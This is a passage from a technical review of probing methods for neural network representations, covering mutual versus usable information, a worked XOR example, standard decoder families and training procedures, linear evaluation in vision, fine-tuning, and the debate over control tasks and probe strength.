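The reason is the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio's comparison of layers already ran up against. If a network computes $r$ from an input $X$ and from nothing else that bears on the target, then

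$$I(Y; r) \le I(Y; X).$$

Anyone who has the input $X$ can compute the representation $r$ and apply any decoder to it, so the best predictor from $X$ is at least as good as the best predictor from $r$. No representation holds more Shannon information (also called mutual information) about a target $Y$ than the input does. If the network is also *invertible*, meaning that different inputs always give different representations, then $X$ can be recovered from $r$, so $I(Y; r) = I(Y; X)$.

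Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT. If no two sentences produce the same vector, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves, so on this definition there is nothing left to measure with a probe. They considered the uniqueness assumption mild because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts give different vectors at the last token, with probability one, in the usual kind of language model, a transformer that reads text from left to right. The distance between the vectors for two prompts is a very smooth (*real-analytic*) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper constructs weights for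 which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case, so randomly chosen initial weights have zero probability of giving two different prompts the same vector. It then proves that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

They also looked for collisions in practice and found none in about 5 billion comparisons between the vectors of 100,000 prompts. In a further test on GPT-2 Small, they used the vectors at every position of one layer to recover all 100 20-token prompts exactly, trying candidate tokens one position at a time. This took 28 seconds per prompt on average.

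Computers store numbers with limited precision, so representations that differ may differ by very little. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions, but the separation between the hardest-to-distinguish prompts could shrink substantially with longer texts and with aggressive rounding of the weights. Nikolaou and colleagues, however, found that rounding the weights increased the smallest distance in the three models they tested, so the effect of rounding seems to depend on the measure and the model. They leave the question open for image transformers, which may well discard some of their input.

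Every layer of a language model therefore has the same mutual information with a target as the prompt does. This holds even for a network with random weights, since the proof covers models before training. Comparing two language models by mutual information would thus give a tie on every target, whatever the models had learned. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical problem with a unique answer. The question determines the answer, so $H(Y \mid X) = 0$, and a model given the question already has all the information about the answer in Shannon's sense, though it may be unable to work the answer out.

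### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them, but they are useless to anyone else. Xu and colleagues therefore include the limits of the person or program making the prediction in their definition of information.

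The definition begins with a *predictive family* $\mathcal V$, the decoder family in a form that outputs probabilities. Each function $f$ in it takes either a representation $r$ or the symbol $\varnothing$, for "no representation", and returns a probability distribution over the target's values. The family must also satisfy *optional ignorance*, which means that if a function in the family outputs a distribution $P$ for some input, the family must contain a function that outputs $P$ for every $r$ and for $\varnothing$. A linear decoder with softmax meets this condition because setting its weights to zero and adjusting its constants produces any such fixed prediction.

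The *$\mathcal V$-entropy* of the target is the lowest cross-entropy that functions in the family can reach or approach, without the representation and with it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid r) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](y)\big].$$

*Predictive $\mathcal V$-information*, or usable information, is the difference:

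$$I_{\mathcal V}(r \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid r).$$

Usable information is never negative, because optional ignorance lets the decoder ignore a representation that doesn't help, and it is zero if the representation and the target are independent. If $\mathcal V$ contains all possible functions, it equals mutual information. Unlike mutual information, usable information can differ between the two directions, hence the arrow. For example, cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. If $r$ is such a function of $Y$, then $r$ is easy to predict from $Y$, but $Y$ is nearly impossible to predict from $r$.

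For a categorical target and a family that can output any fixed distribution, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ equals $H(Y)$, so usable information is the best lower bound on mutual information that the family can provide. Part of the decoder's error $D$ is unavoidable for every member of the family, and the rest comes from imperfect training. Only the error from imperfect training is measurement error, because the unavoidable part reflects how hard the information is for this family to extract, which is part of the quantity being measured.

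$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ cancels when two representations are compared using the same target and decoder family. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses this to show that the difference between two probes' cross-entropies estimates the difference in usable information. It also defines a conditional version, which counts only the usable information a representation adds to a baseline. Usable information is measured in bits, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls this common scale the framework's key strength.

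### An example with two bits

A small example shows how the choice of decoder family can reverse a comparison. Let $a$ and $b$ be two independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1. The target is $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Its entropy is 1 bit. Representation A holds the pair $(a, b)$. Representation B holds a single bit, which is $a$ XOR $b$ flipped by noise with probability 0.1.

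A determines the target, so its mutual information is 1 bit. B leaves an uncertainty of $-0.1 \log_2 0.1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 = 0.469$ bits, so its mutual information is 0.531 bits.

Suppose we train a linear logistic decoder on each. On A, the decoder computes a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and predicts that the target is 1 with probability $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. There are four equally likely cases.

| $a, b$ | Target | Score | Cost in bits |
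|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | $c$ | $\log_2(1 + e^{s})$ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 + c$ | $\log_2(1 + e^{s})$ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | $w_2 + c$ | $\log_2(1 + e^{-s})$ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | $w_1 + c$ | $\log_2(1 + e^{-s})$ |

The scores should be low in the top two rows and high in the bottom two, but each pair adds up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, so both pairs have the same average, $m$. The loss is a convex function of the score, so the average loss is at least $\log_2(1 + e^{m})$ for the top pair and at least $\log_2(1 + e^{-m})$ for the bottom pair. The mean of these two bounds is smallest at $m = 0$, where it is 1 bit, so the average loss over all four rows is at least 1 bit. The decoder reaches this minimum when $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ are all zero and it predicts 50% for every row. The linear usable information in A is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

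The decoder has one input on B. With a weight of 4.39 and a constant of −2.20, it predicts that the target is 1 with probability 0.9 when the input is 1 and 0.1 when the input is 0. These are the true probabilities, so the cross-entropy is 0.469 bits and the decoder extracts all 0.531 bits.

Finally, if the decoder can also use products of pairs of entries, it can compute the score $s = k(a + b - 2ab - \tfrac12)$ on A, which equals $k/2$ when the target is 1 and $-k/2$ when it is 0. As $k$ grows, the cross-entropy approaches zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. B has only one entry, so the only new term is its square, which changes nothing because the square of 0 or 1 is the number itself.

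| | Mutual information | Linear logistic decoder | Decoder with product term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Representation B | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

Each decoder gives a valid lower bound, but the linear bounds are higher for B and the others are higher for A. Both results are correct as statements about usable information, and a linear decoder can in fact do more with B. Which representation holds more usable information about the target therefore depends on the decoder family.

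Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, found the same dependence in measures of similarity. Two representations may differ under a restricted family but be equivalent under a more expressive one. They also showed that model stitching measures a form of usable information, with a family made up of the second model's head and the permitted stitching maps. Researchers need to try stitching in both directions, because a good stitch in one direction doesn't show that two representations hold the same usable information about a target.

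### Bits and accuracy can disagree

The result depends on the score as well as the decoder family. Suppose a linear decoder on A answers "1" whenever $a + b$ is greater than ½. It is wrong for only one of the four inputs, (1, 1), so its accuracy is 75%, even though the linear logistic family extracts 0 bits from A.

This happens because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A logistic decoder with weights of 2 and a constant of −1 makes these choices. Its loss is 0.45 bits in each of the three cases it gets right and 4.40 bits in the fourth, an average of 1.44 bits. Always answering "50%" gives a lower loss of 1 bit, so training on cross-entropy leads the decoder away from the 75% solution.

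A decoder could also apply the threshold and then assign a calibrated probability to each answer. An answer of "0" is always right, and an answer of "1" is right two thirds of the time, so this decoder extracts 0.31 bits. But a threshold followed by a table of probabilities is a different decoder family from the linear logistic one.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, calculated the range of estimated information that a given accuracy allows. If two classes are equally likely, and a decoder is 75% accurate and never gives the right answer a probability below 0.01, their formula allows anything from −1.41 to 0.75 bits. They suspect that accuracy is still usually a good substitute, and consider the extreme cases unlikely in practice. A researcher who wants to report bits should still measure cross-entropy.

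### $R^2$ as usable information

$R^2$ fits into the same framework. Let the family consist of decoders that make a linear prediction $\hat y$ and then output a bell curve around it with a fixed variance of ½, together with fixed curves of the same width. In *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1.44 bits), the cost of one prediction is $(y - \hat y)^2$ plus a constant. The constant cancels, and the usable information is the variance of the target minus the smallest mean squared error:

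$$I_{\mathcal V}(r \to Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{MSE} = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

When two models are tested on the same target, the target's variance is the same for both, so ranking them by the best linear $R^2$ gives the same order as ranking them by this usable information.

The number of nats is not a lower bound on mutual information. If the ball's column has a variance of 500 and the best linear decoder has an $R^2$ of 0.975, the formula gives 487.5 nats, yet identifying one of 101 whole-number columns takes at most 6.7 bits. The figure is so large because the family predicts with a narrow bell curve, which fits very poorly when the ball could be anywhere, so the loss without the representation is very high. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) shows that this inflation can't occur if the prediction made without the representation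 is at least as close to the truth as the average of the predictions made with it.

### How computation can create usable information

The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. In the two-bit example, a network layer that replaces $(a, b)$ with $a$ XOR $b$ leaves the mutual information at 1 bit but raises the linear usable information from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give encryption as another example. Someone with unlimited computing power could decipher the encrypted text, so it has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text. For a family of ordinary language-processing programs, however, the encrypted text has almost no usable information, so deciphering it increases the usable information.

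In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) prefer to say that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any new information. The mathematics is the same either way, and it makes Alain and Bengio's point about the lion photograph precise.

Choi and colleagues tested the distinction on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers. They trained linear probes to identify which of 76 words a clip contained. The estimated information was highest in a middle layer and lower in later ones. They then trained all the layers above the one under study together with the probe, in effect using the rest of the network as a bigger decoder. This recovered more information at every layer, and the estimate dropped steeply only near the end, where few layers were left to serve as the decoder. Much of the information that the linear probes missed was therefore still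 in the representations, in a form those probes couldn't extract.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to training data. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from their rules and self-play, used no human games, yet its trained weights clearly contain something useful. Classical theory struggles to explain this because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. Unlike usable information, this measure involves no target, so it does not replace decoders for comparing what two models encode about the ball's position.

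### Estimating usable information from samples

Mutual information is hard to estimate when it is large. McAllester and Stratos proved that if a method gives a valid lower bound with 99% confidence for every possible distribution, then with $N$ samples that bound will almost always be at most $2 \ln N + 5$ nats. With a million samples, the limit is 47 bits, and certifying 200 bits would take about $10^{29}$ samples. The limit hardly matters for parts of speech, which have an entropy of about 3 bits, but it matters for a high-entropy target such as a whole picture. It applies to methods that assume nothing about the distribution, so a researcher who knows the target's entropy in advance can get a bound above it.

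For usable information, Xu and colleagues proved a guarantee that depends on the family. Suppose that the logarithms of the decoder's probabilities stay between $-B$ and $B$. Let $\hat I_{\mathcal V}$ be the usable information calculated from $N$ samples, with the best function for those samples. Then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$\big|I_{\mathcal V} - \hat I_{\mathcal V}\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

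The *Rademacher complexity* $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise in $N$ samples. It is large for families that overfit easily and typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

The guarantee can be loose. Xu and colleagues derive it for linear decoders with a fixed spread and small weights. If the representation and the target are vectors of length at most 1, their formula gives a margin of 0.35 nats with 10,000 samples at 95% confidence. The usable information can't exceed 0.5 nats in this setting, so the margin is nearly useless. With a million samples, the margin falls to 0.035 nats.

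In practice, researchers train a decoder by gradient descent and score it on new data, without finding the best function in the family. Zhang and colleagues note that an estimate can therefore fall slightly below zero, even though usable information cannot, and they treat anything under 0.01 bits as zero. With little training data, the estimate can fall much lower. Pimentel and Cotterell found that a decoder trained on BERT's long vectors then overfitted and predicted grammatical labels worse than if it had ignored the representation. They propose a measure that depends on the number of training examples and, under certain technical conditions, approaches usable information as that number grows.

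## Which decoders are in standard use, and how is each trained?

To measure usable information, a researcher must choose a decoder family and train a decoder that performs nearly as well as the best one in that family. Most published comparisons draw from the same few families, and the procedure is nearly the same for each.

### The procedure

1. Choose the target and the score, such as the ball's column and $R^2$.
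2. Split the data by source. If the 10,000 pictures are frames from 200 videos, neighbouring frames look almost the same, and a random split would put near-copies of training pictures into the test set. All frames from one video should therefore go into the same set, and so should all sentences from one document or all scans of one patient.
3. Run the same inputs through each frozen model and store the activations.
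4. Choose a layer and a way of *pooling*. A transformer computes one vector per token (in an image model, a token is a small square patch of the picture), but most decoders need a single vector per input. Common choices are the average of the vectors, the largest value in each entry, the last token's vector, and the vector of the *class token*, an extra token that many encoders use to summarise the whole input.
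5. *Standardize* each entry of the representation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both figures should come from the training set only.
6. Train several versions of the decoder and keep the one with the best validation score. If the layer and the pooling are still open, this is the place to choose them.
7. Score that version on the test set, once.
8. Repeat with other random seeds and other splits. Barez and colleagues count stability across both among the standards for probing studies.

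Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026), in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, followed most of these steps with models trained on DNA. They combined up to six kinds of pooling with two kinds of decoder, trained each combination on 90% of the training data, and used the other 10% to choose among them. They also report the best test score over all combinations, but only to show how much the choice matters.

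A probe's accuracy can depend a lot on which layer it reads and where inside that layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on image and language models. They probed eight places inside each layer, such as the output of its attention part. Most researchers probe the output of the last layer. Across 15 image models and 18 datasets, the best place beat that one by up to 10 percentage points. They chose the best place by its test accuracy, so this gain is an upper limit. A fixed choice, the values just after the last layer's nonlinear function, beat the usual place in 63.7% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset and recovered 42% of the possible gain on average. Some of this improvement may come from the decoder, since the vectors at that place generally have more entries,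 which gives a linear probe more weights.

### Logistic and ridge regression

*Logistic regression* is the usual linear decoder for categories. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q(y_i \mid r_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2.$$

No formula gives the answer directly, but the loss is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

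*Ridge regression* is the usual linear decoder for numbers. It minimises the squared error plus the same kind of penalty, and this problem does have a direct solution. With the training representations in the rows of $X$, the targets in $Y$, and both centred on zero,

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

Ridge regression also works for categories if each category gets its own column of zeros and ones in $Y$ and the decoder picks the category whose column has the largest prediction. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026) used it on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and tried many values of $\lambda$ because the result was very sensitive to it on some datasets, especially small ones. For an encoder with 250 million parameters, fitting all the linear and nearest-neighbour probes took less than five minutes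 on one H100 chip, most of it spent running the encoder.

The penalty is also the reason for standardizing in step 5. Suppose the representation is a single number with values −1, 0 and 1, and the targets are −10, 0 and 10. The formula gives $w = 20/(2+\lambda)$, so with $\lambda = 2$ the weight is 5 and the predictions are −5, 0 and 5. If the model had stored the same number ten times larger, as −10, 0 and 10, the weight would be $200/202 = 0.99$ and the predictions −9.9, 0 and 9.9. The information is the same, but the penalty halves the predictions in the first case and shrinks them by only 1% in the second. Standardizing removes this difference by putting both versions on the same scale.

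Real models have entries on very different scales. *DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2025) describes an image encoder with 7 billion parameters in which a few entries of the vectors grew far larger than the rest, with similar values for every patch and every picture. Removing these entries from the trained model made little difference to its performance, so they probably carry little information. The paper recommends applying the model's own final normalization to the last layer. On earlier layers, this normalization sometimes lowered the scores, and ordinary standardization worked better.

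Every field that trains probes uses linear decoders, though they fail to decode targets such as the distance from the centre and the XOR of two bits.

### Nearest neighbours and MLPs

The *k-nearest-neighbour* decoder (k-NN) has no weights at all. For a new representation $r$, it finds the $k$ training representations closest to $r$, a set written $N_k(r)$, and takes a majority vote among their labels:

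$$\hat y = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{i \in N_k(r)} \mathbf 1[y_i = c].$$

For a $k$-nearest-neighbour decoder, the researcher only has to choose $k$ and a measure of distance. The decoder can handle XOR, since the nearest neighbours of (1, 1) are other copies of (1, 1) with the same label. Its weakness is that entries irrelevant to the label also affect the distance. If one entry gives the ball's strip and 767 others describe the background, the nearest neighbours will be pictures with similar backgrounds, whereas a linear decoder can set the weights on those 767 entries to zero.

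k-NN is mostly a quick check in image research, and the gap to a linear decoder varies a great deal between encoders. Psomas and colleagues (2025), in *Attention, Please!*, compared the two on ImageNet. For DINOv2, an earlier relative of DINOv3, k-NN reached 83.5% and a linear decoder 85.2%. For MAE, an encoder that learned by filling in hidden parts of photographs, the figures were 46.1% and 67.7%.

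An MLP can also learn such nonlinear targets if it has enough units and training examples. Its loss isn't convex, so the result depends on the random starting weights, which makes step 8 more important than for a linear decoder. Datta and colleagues used intermediate layers of 512 and 256 units and averaged over five seeds. Researchers in language, biology and robotics usually train both an MLP and a linear decoder to see whether a ranking depends on the decoder being linear, as Vakalis did with the two world models.

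### Attentive probes

None of these decoders can recover what pooling has removed. Suppose a picture is divided into left, middle and right patches, one of which contains a ball. Each patch vector holds two numbers. The first is 3 if the patch contains the ball and 0 if not, and the second is the patch's column, 10, 50 or 90. The average of the three vectors is (1, 50) wherever the ball is, so no decoder could locate the ball from it.

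An *attentive probe* learns how to weight the tokens. In the simplest version it has one *query*, a vector $u$ of the same length as the token vectors $x_i$. It multiplies the query with each token vector, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and gives the weighted sum to a linear decoder:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{u \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{u \cdot x_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i a_i x_i, \qquad \hat y = w \cdot z + b.$$

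With the query $u = (1, 0)$, the ball's patch gets a score of 3 and the other two get 0. Since $e^3 = 20.1$ and $e^0 = 1$, the weights are $20.1/22.1 = 0.91$ for the ball's patch and $1/22.1 = 0.045$ for each of the others.

| Ball's patch | Scores | Average vector | Weighted sum $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (column 10) | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 50 | 2.73, 15.4 |
| Middle (column 50) | 0, 3, 0 | 1, 50 | 2.73, 50.0 |
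| Right (column 90) | 0, 0, 3 | 1, 50 | 2.73, 84.6 |

The linear decoder only has to stretch 15.4, 50 and 84.6 to 10, 50 and 90. Gradient descent trains $u$, $w$ and $b$ together while the encoder stays frozen.

Most attentive probes have several queries, each with its own weights, so one can attend to a bird's beak and another to its tail. With MAE features, Psomas and colleagues got 71.7% accuracy using one query and 75.1% using twelve.

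Probes for video are larger. In *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, Bardes and colleagues (2024) gave the probe all the token vectors from several clips at once. To test an image encoder, they ran it on each frame separately and gave the probe the joined outputs. Later probes added transformer layers before the query so that information can pass between the token vectors. Such a probe can compare frames and detect motion itself, even if the encoder has only ever processed still images.

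### Edge probes and structural probes

Some targets in language belong to a pair of phrases. In "I eat strawberry ice cream", for example, the last three words name the thing eaten. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, designed the *edge probe* for such relations. The researcher marks the two spans of text, here "eat" and "strawberry ice cream". The probe shortens or reshapes each word vector with a learned linear map, pools the vectors within each span by attention, and joins the two results $z_1$ and $z_2$. A two-layer MLP then gives each possible label its own probability:

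$$q(\text{label} \mid z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{label}}([z_1; z_2]).$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy of a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, so a pair can have several labels or none. The probe pools only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it gets about the rest of the sentence must come through the encoder's vectors for those words. The probe is given the spans, so its scores aren't comparable with those of systems that have to find them.

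Tenney and colleagues compared four encoders on tasks ranging from tagging parts of speech to resolving *coreference*, or deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. They first had to map the spans of text onto each model's tokens. On one coreference dataset, the larger BERT model scored 7.4 points higher than the older encoder ELMo on F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and false labels. Over all tasks, the lead was 2.7 points. For BERT and GPT, a learned weighted average of all layers scored 1 to 3 points higher than the top layer joined to the model's input vectors.

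The *structural probe* has an even more specific target. Linguists describe a sentence as a tree, in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. In "young dogs chase cats", "dogs" and "cats" hang from "chase", and "young" hangs from "dogs". The distance between two words is the number of steps along the tree, so "young" and "cats" are 3 apart. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix $B$ that turns these distances into squared distances between word vectors:

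$$d_B(i, j)^2 = \lVert B(r_i - r_j) \rVert^2.$$

Training adjusts $B$ to reduce the gap between $d_B^2$ and the tree distance, averaged over pairs of words.

The distance is squared because ordinary distances can't reproduce most trees. If three words all hang from a fourth, each is 1 step from it and 2 steps from the others. Two points at distance 1 from a centre are 2 apart only if they lie on opposite sides of it, and three points can't all be opposite each other. Squared distances avoid this problem because each step in the tree can have its own perpendicular direction. With "chase" at (0, 0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "cats" at (0, 1, 0) and "young" at (1, 0, 1), the squared distance between "young" and "cats" is $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, which is the number of steps between them in the tree.

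A second matrix is trained so that $\lVert B r_i \rVert^2$ gives a word's depth in the tree. These depths show which of two words connected in the tree depends on the other. Neither matrix gives the type of relation, such as subject or object. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. Hewitt writes in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that connecting each word to its nearest word after the transformation gives roughly the tree a linguist would draw.

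### Linear evaluation in vision

Research on *self-supervised* image encoders, which learn from pictures without labels, relies on trained decoders more than any other field, because the encoders' own heads are trained for such different tasks. SimCLR (2020) is a typical early example. Its developers trained it to recognise altered copies of the same photograph, removed the head, froze the encoder, and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's labels. This procedure is called *linear evaluation*, and accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures became the standard way to rank encoders.

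In the yearly results listed by Siméoni and colleagues, the best self-supervised accuracy rose from 38.2% in 2018 to 68.6% in 2019, 75.3% in 2020, 82.3% in 2021 and 86.5% in 2023. DINOv3 reached 88.4% in 2025. The best encoder in their comparison that learned from captioned images reached 89.3%.

The DINOv3 paper trains a linear layer on the normalized class token of DINOv3 and its rivals for 10 passes through the data. It tries 30 combinations of 15 learning rates and two penalties, and chooses the best using the same validation pictures as for the reported scores. That breaks step 7, but with 50,000 pictures the standard error is only about 0.14 points, so luck can't have raised the scores much. The paper also tests the trained classifiers on other collections of photographs. DINOv3 led DINOv2 by 1.1 points on ImageNet, but by 12.6 points on ObjectNet, which has deliberately difficult photographs.

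Details vary even among papers that claim to follow the standard protocol. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) averages the patch vectors and trains for 100 passes. Psomas and colleagues argue that relying on any single summary vector, whether the class token or the average, puts some encoders at a disadvantage. Encoders like DINO learn by comparing whole images, which pushes information into the summary vector, while MAE is trained only to reconstruct individual patches, so its information stays spread across them.

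Their results support this. An attentive probe raised MAE from 67.7% to 75.6%, but DINO only from 77.3% to 77.8%. The largest gain, from 32.7% to 57.0%, went to DiT, which was designed to generate images rather than summarise them. Some rankings also changed, with MAE well behind the encoder BYOL under linear evaluation (67.7% against 74.3%) but slightly ahead with the attentive probe (75.6% against 75.1%).

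The way the attentive probe combines patches accounts for at least part of its gain. The probe has more weights, about 1.4 million instead of 0.8 million for MAE, but Psomas and colleagues also built a version with little more than 200,000 weights that still reached 70.3%.

Attentive probes are now common in video research. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues used one with four transformer layers. Their best encoder averaged 88.2% accuracy over six benchmarks and scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2, where the task is to recognise what people's hands are doing with objects. For most benchmarks, they trained 20 classifiers at once with different learning rates and penalties, and reported the best one. Siméoni and colleagues were more careful in their video tests and chose the settings on a tenth of the training data. The kind of probe can make a bigger difference than most improvements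 to an encoder. In *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), the same frozen video encoder scored 43.4 with averaged vectors and 62.0 with an attentive probe.

### Full fine-tuning

The older alternative is *fine-tuning*, in which training continues on the new task and changes the encoder along with the new head. With $\theta$ for the encoder's weights and $\phi$ for the decoder's, the two methods solve different problems:

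$$\text{frozen: } \min_{\phi}\, \mathbb E\big[L(g_\phi(f_\theta(x)), y)\big], \qquad \text{fine-tuned: } \min_{\theta,\, \phi}\, \mathbb E\big[L(g_\phi(f_\theta(x)), y)\big].$$

Fine-tuning measures how good the encoder is as a starting point for more training, which is what matters to someone who plans to fine-tune it anyway. But the score describes a new representation, learned partly from the task's labels. Even an untrained network can score high after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning it is just ordinary training. Lighter methods such as LoRA, which trains small additions to the encoder's weight matrices, also change the representation.

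For some encoders the two scores are close. Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, found that fine-tuning improved only modestly on a linear probe. For others they are far apart, and then the rankings can reverse. In the comparison by Psomas and colleagues, MAE was almost ten points behind DINO with a linear probe, but its fine-tuned accuracy was 83.6% against DINO's 82.8%. (The fine-tuned figures come from the encoders' original papers, whose training setups differed, so the small lead means little.)

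Dervishi and colleagues report a clearer reversal for text. After fine-tuning, the recent encoder NeoBERT had an average GLUE score of 88.8, compared with 86.4 for a modernised BERT. With both encoders frozen and a linear probe trained on the average of the last layer's vectors, NeoBERT scored 58.7 and BERT 67.4, so choosing by fine-tuned score would have given the worse frozen encoder. The last layer isn't the best place to probe, at least in BERT, which scored 70.2 three layers earlier.

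The size of the gap also depends on the target. Datta and colleagues divided the frozen score by the fine-tuned score for four DNA models. The ratio was 95 to 100% for promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts, and 60 to 88% for splice sites, the exact points where a cell cuts and rejoins the copy. Most of the fine-tuned scores came from other publications, so the percentages are approximate. Even an exact ratio wouldn't show whether the frozen vectors lack the information about splice sites or hold it in a form that the probes couldn't read, since fine-tuning would help in both cases.

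## How powerful should the decoder be?

A linear probe on a word vector can compute far less than a video probe with its own transformer layers. Researchers, mostly in language processing, have argued since 2019 about how powerful a decoder should be. Some want weak decoders, because a strong one may learn the task by itself and score well on almost any representation. Others want the strongest decoder they can train, because a weak one misses information that the representation contains. Belinkov reviews the dispute without taking a side.

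### Control tasks and selectivity

If a representation makes words easy to tell apart, a flexible part-of-speech probe can score well just by memorising that "dog" is a noun and "ran" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise in this way.

For every distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags drawn more often. The word kept its tag wherever it occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. They then trained the usual probe on these labels and tested it on new sentences. Grammar is no help with this *control task*. The probe has to recognise the word and recall its arbitrary tag. A probe's *selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

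$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

The probes read the first layer of the language model ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, since it could do almost as well on labels unrelated to grammar. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the MLP to 10 units raised it with almost no loss of accuracy.

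The results were less one-sided when the target was the word that each word depends on in the syntax tree. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three targets, which were the word itself, the first word of the sentence and the last word. An MLP got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, got 89.0% and 82.4%. Hewitt and Liang accept that one might prefer an MLP here, because the bilinear probe seems unable to extract some information about the tree.

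Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this. So the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may have little to do with how well it represents grammar.

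Control tasks remain in use, though Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. One recent adaptation assigns labels by position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on internal states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether a state will work when researchers insert it into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn only that position's success rate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes trained on the real labels beat this second control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and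 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### The argument for the strongest decoder

Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. The probe's only input for a new sentence is the representation, so if it predicts linguistic tags well, the representation must carry information about them. Since any decoder gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, deliberately choosing a weaker one makes the estimate worse.

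Zhu and Rudzicz reply that the dichotomy is valid because cross-entropy also depends on the decoder's error. Both arguments seem right. A low cross-entropy guarantees a minimum amount of information in a single representation, but it doesn't show which of two representations has more.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. A control task gives each word only one label, although a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns the label that the word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. They also see no reason for selectivity to penalise memorisation, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

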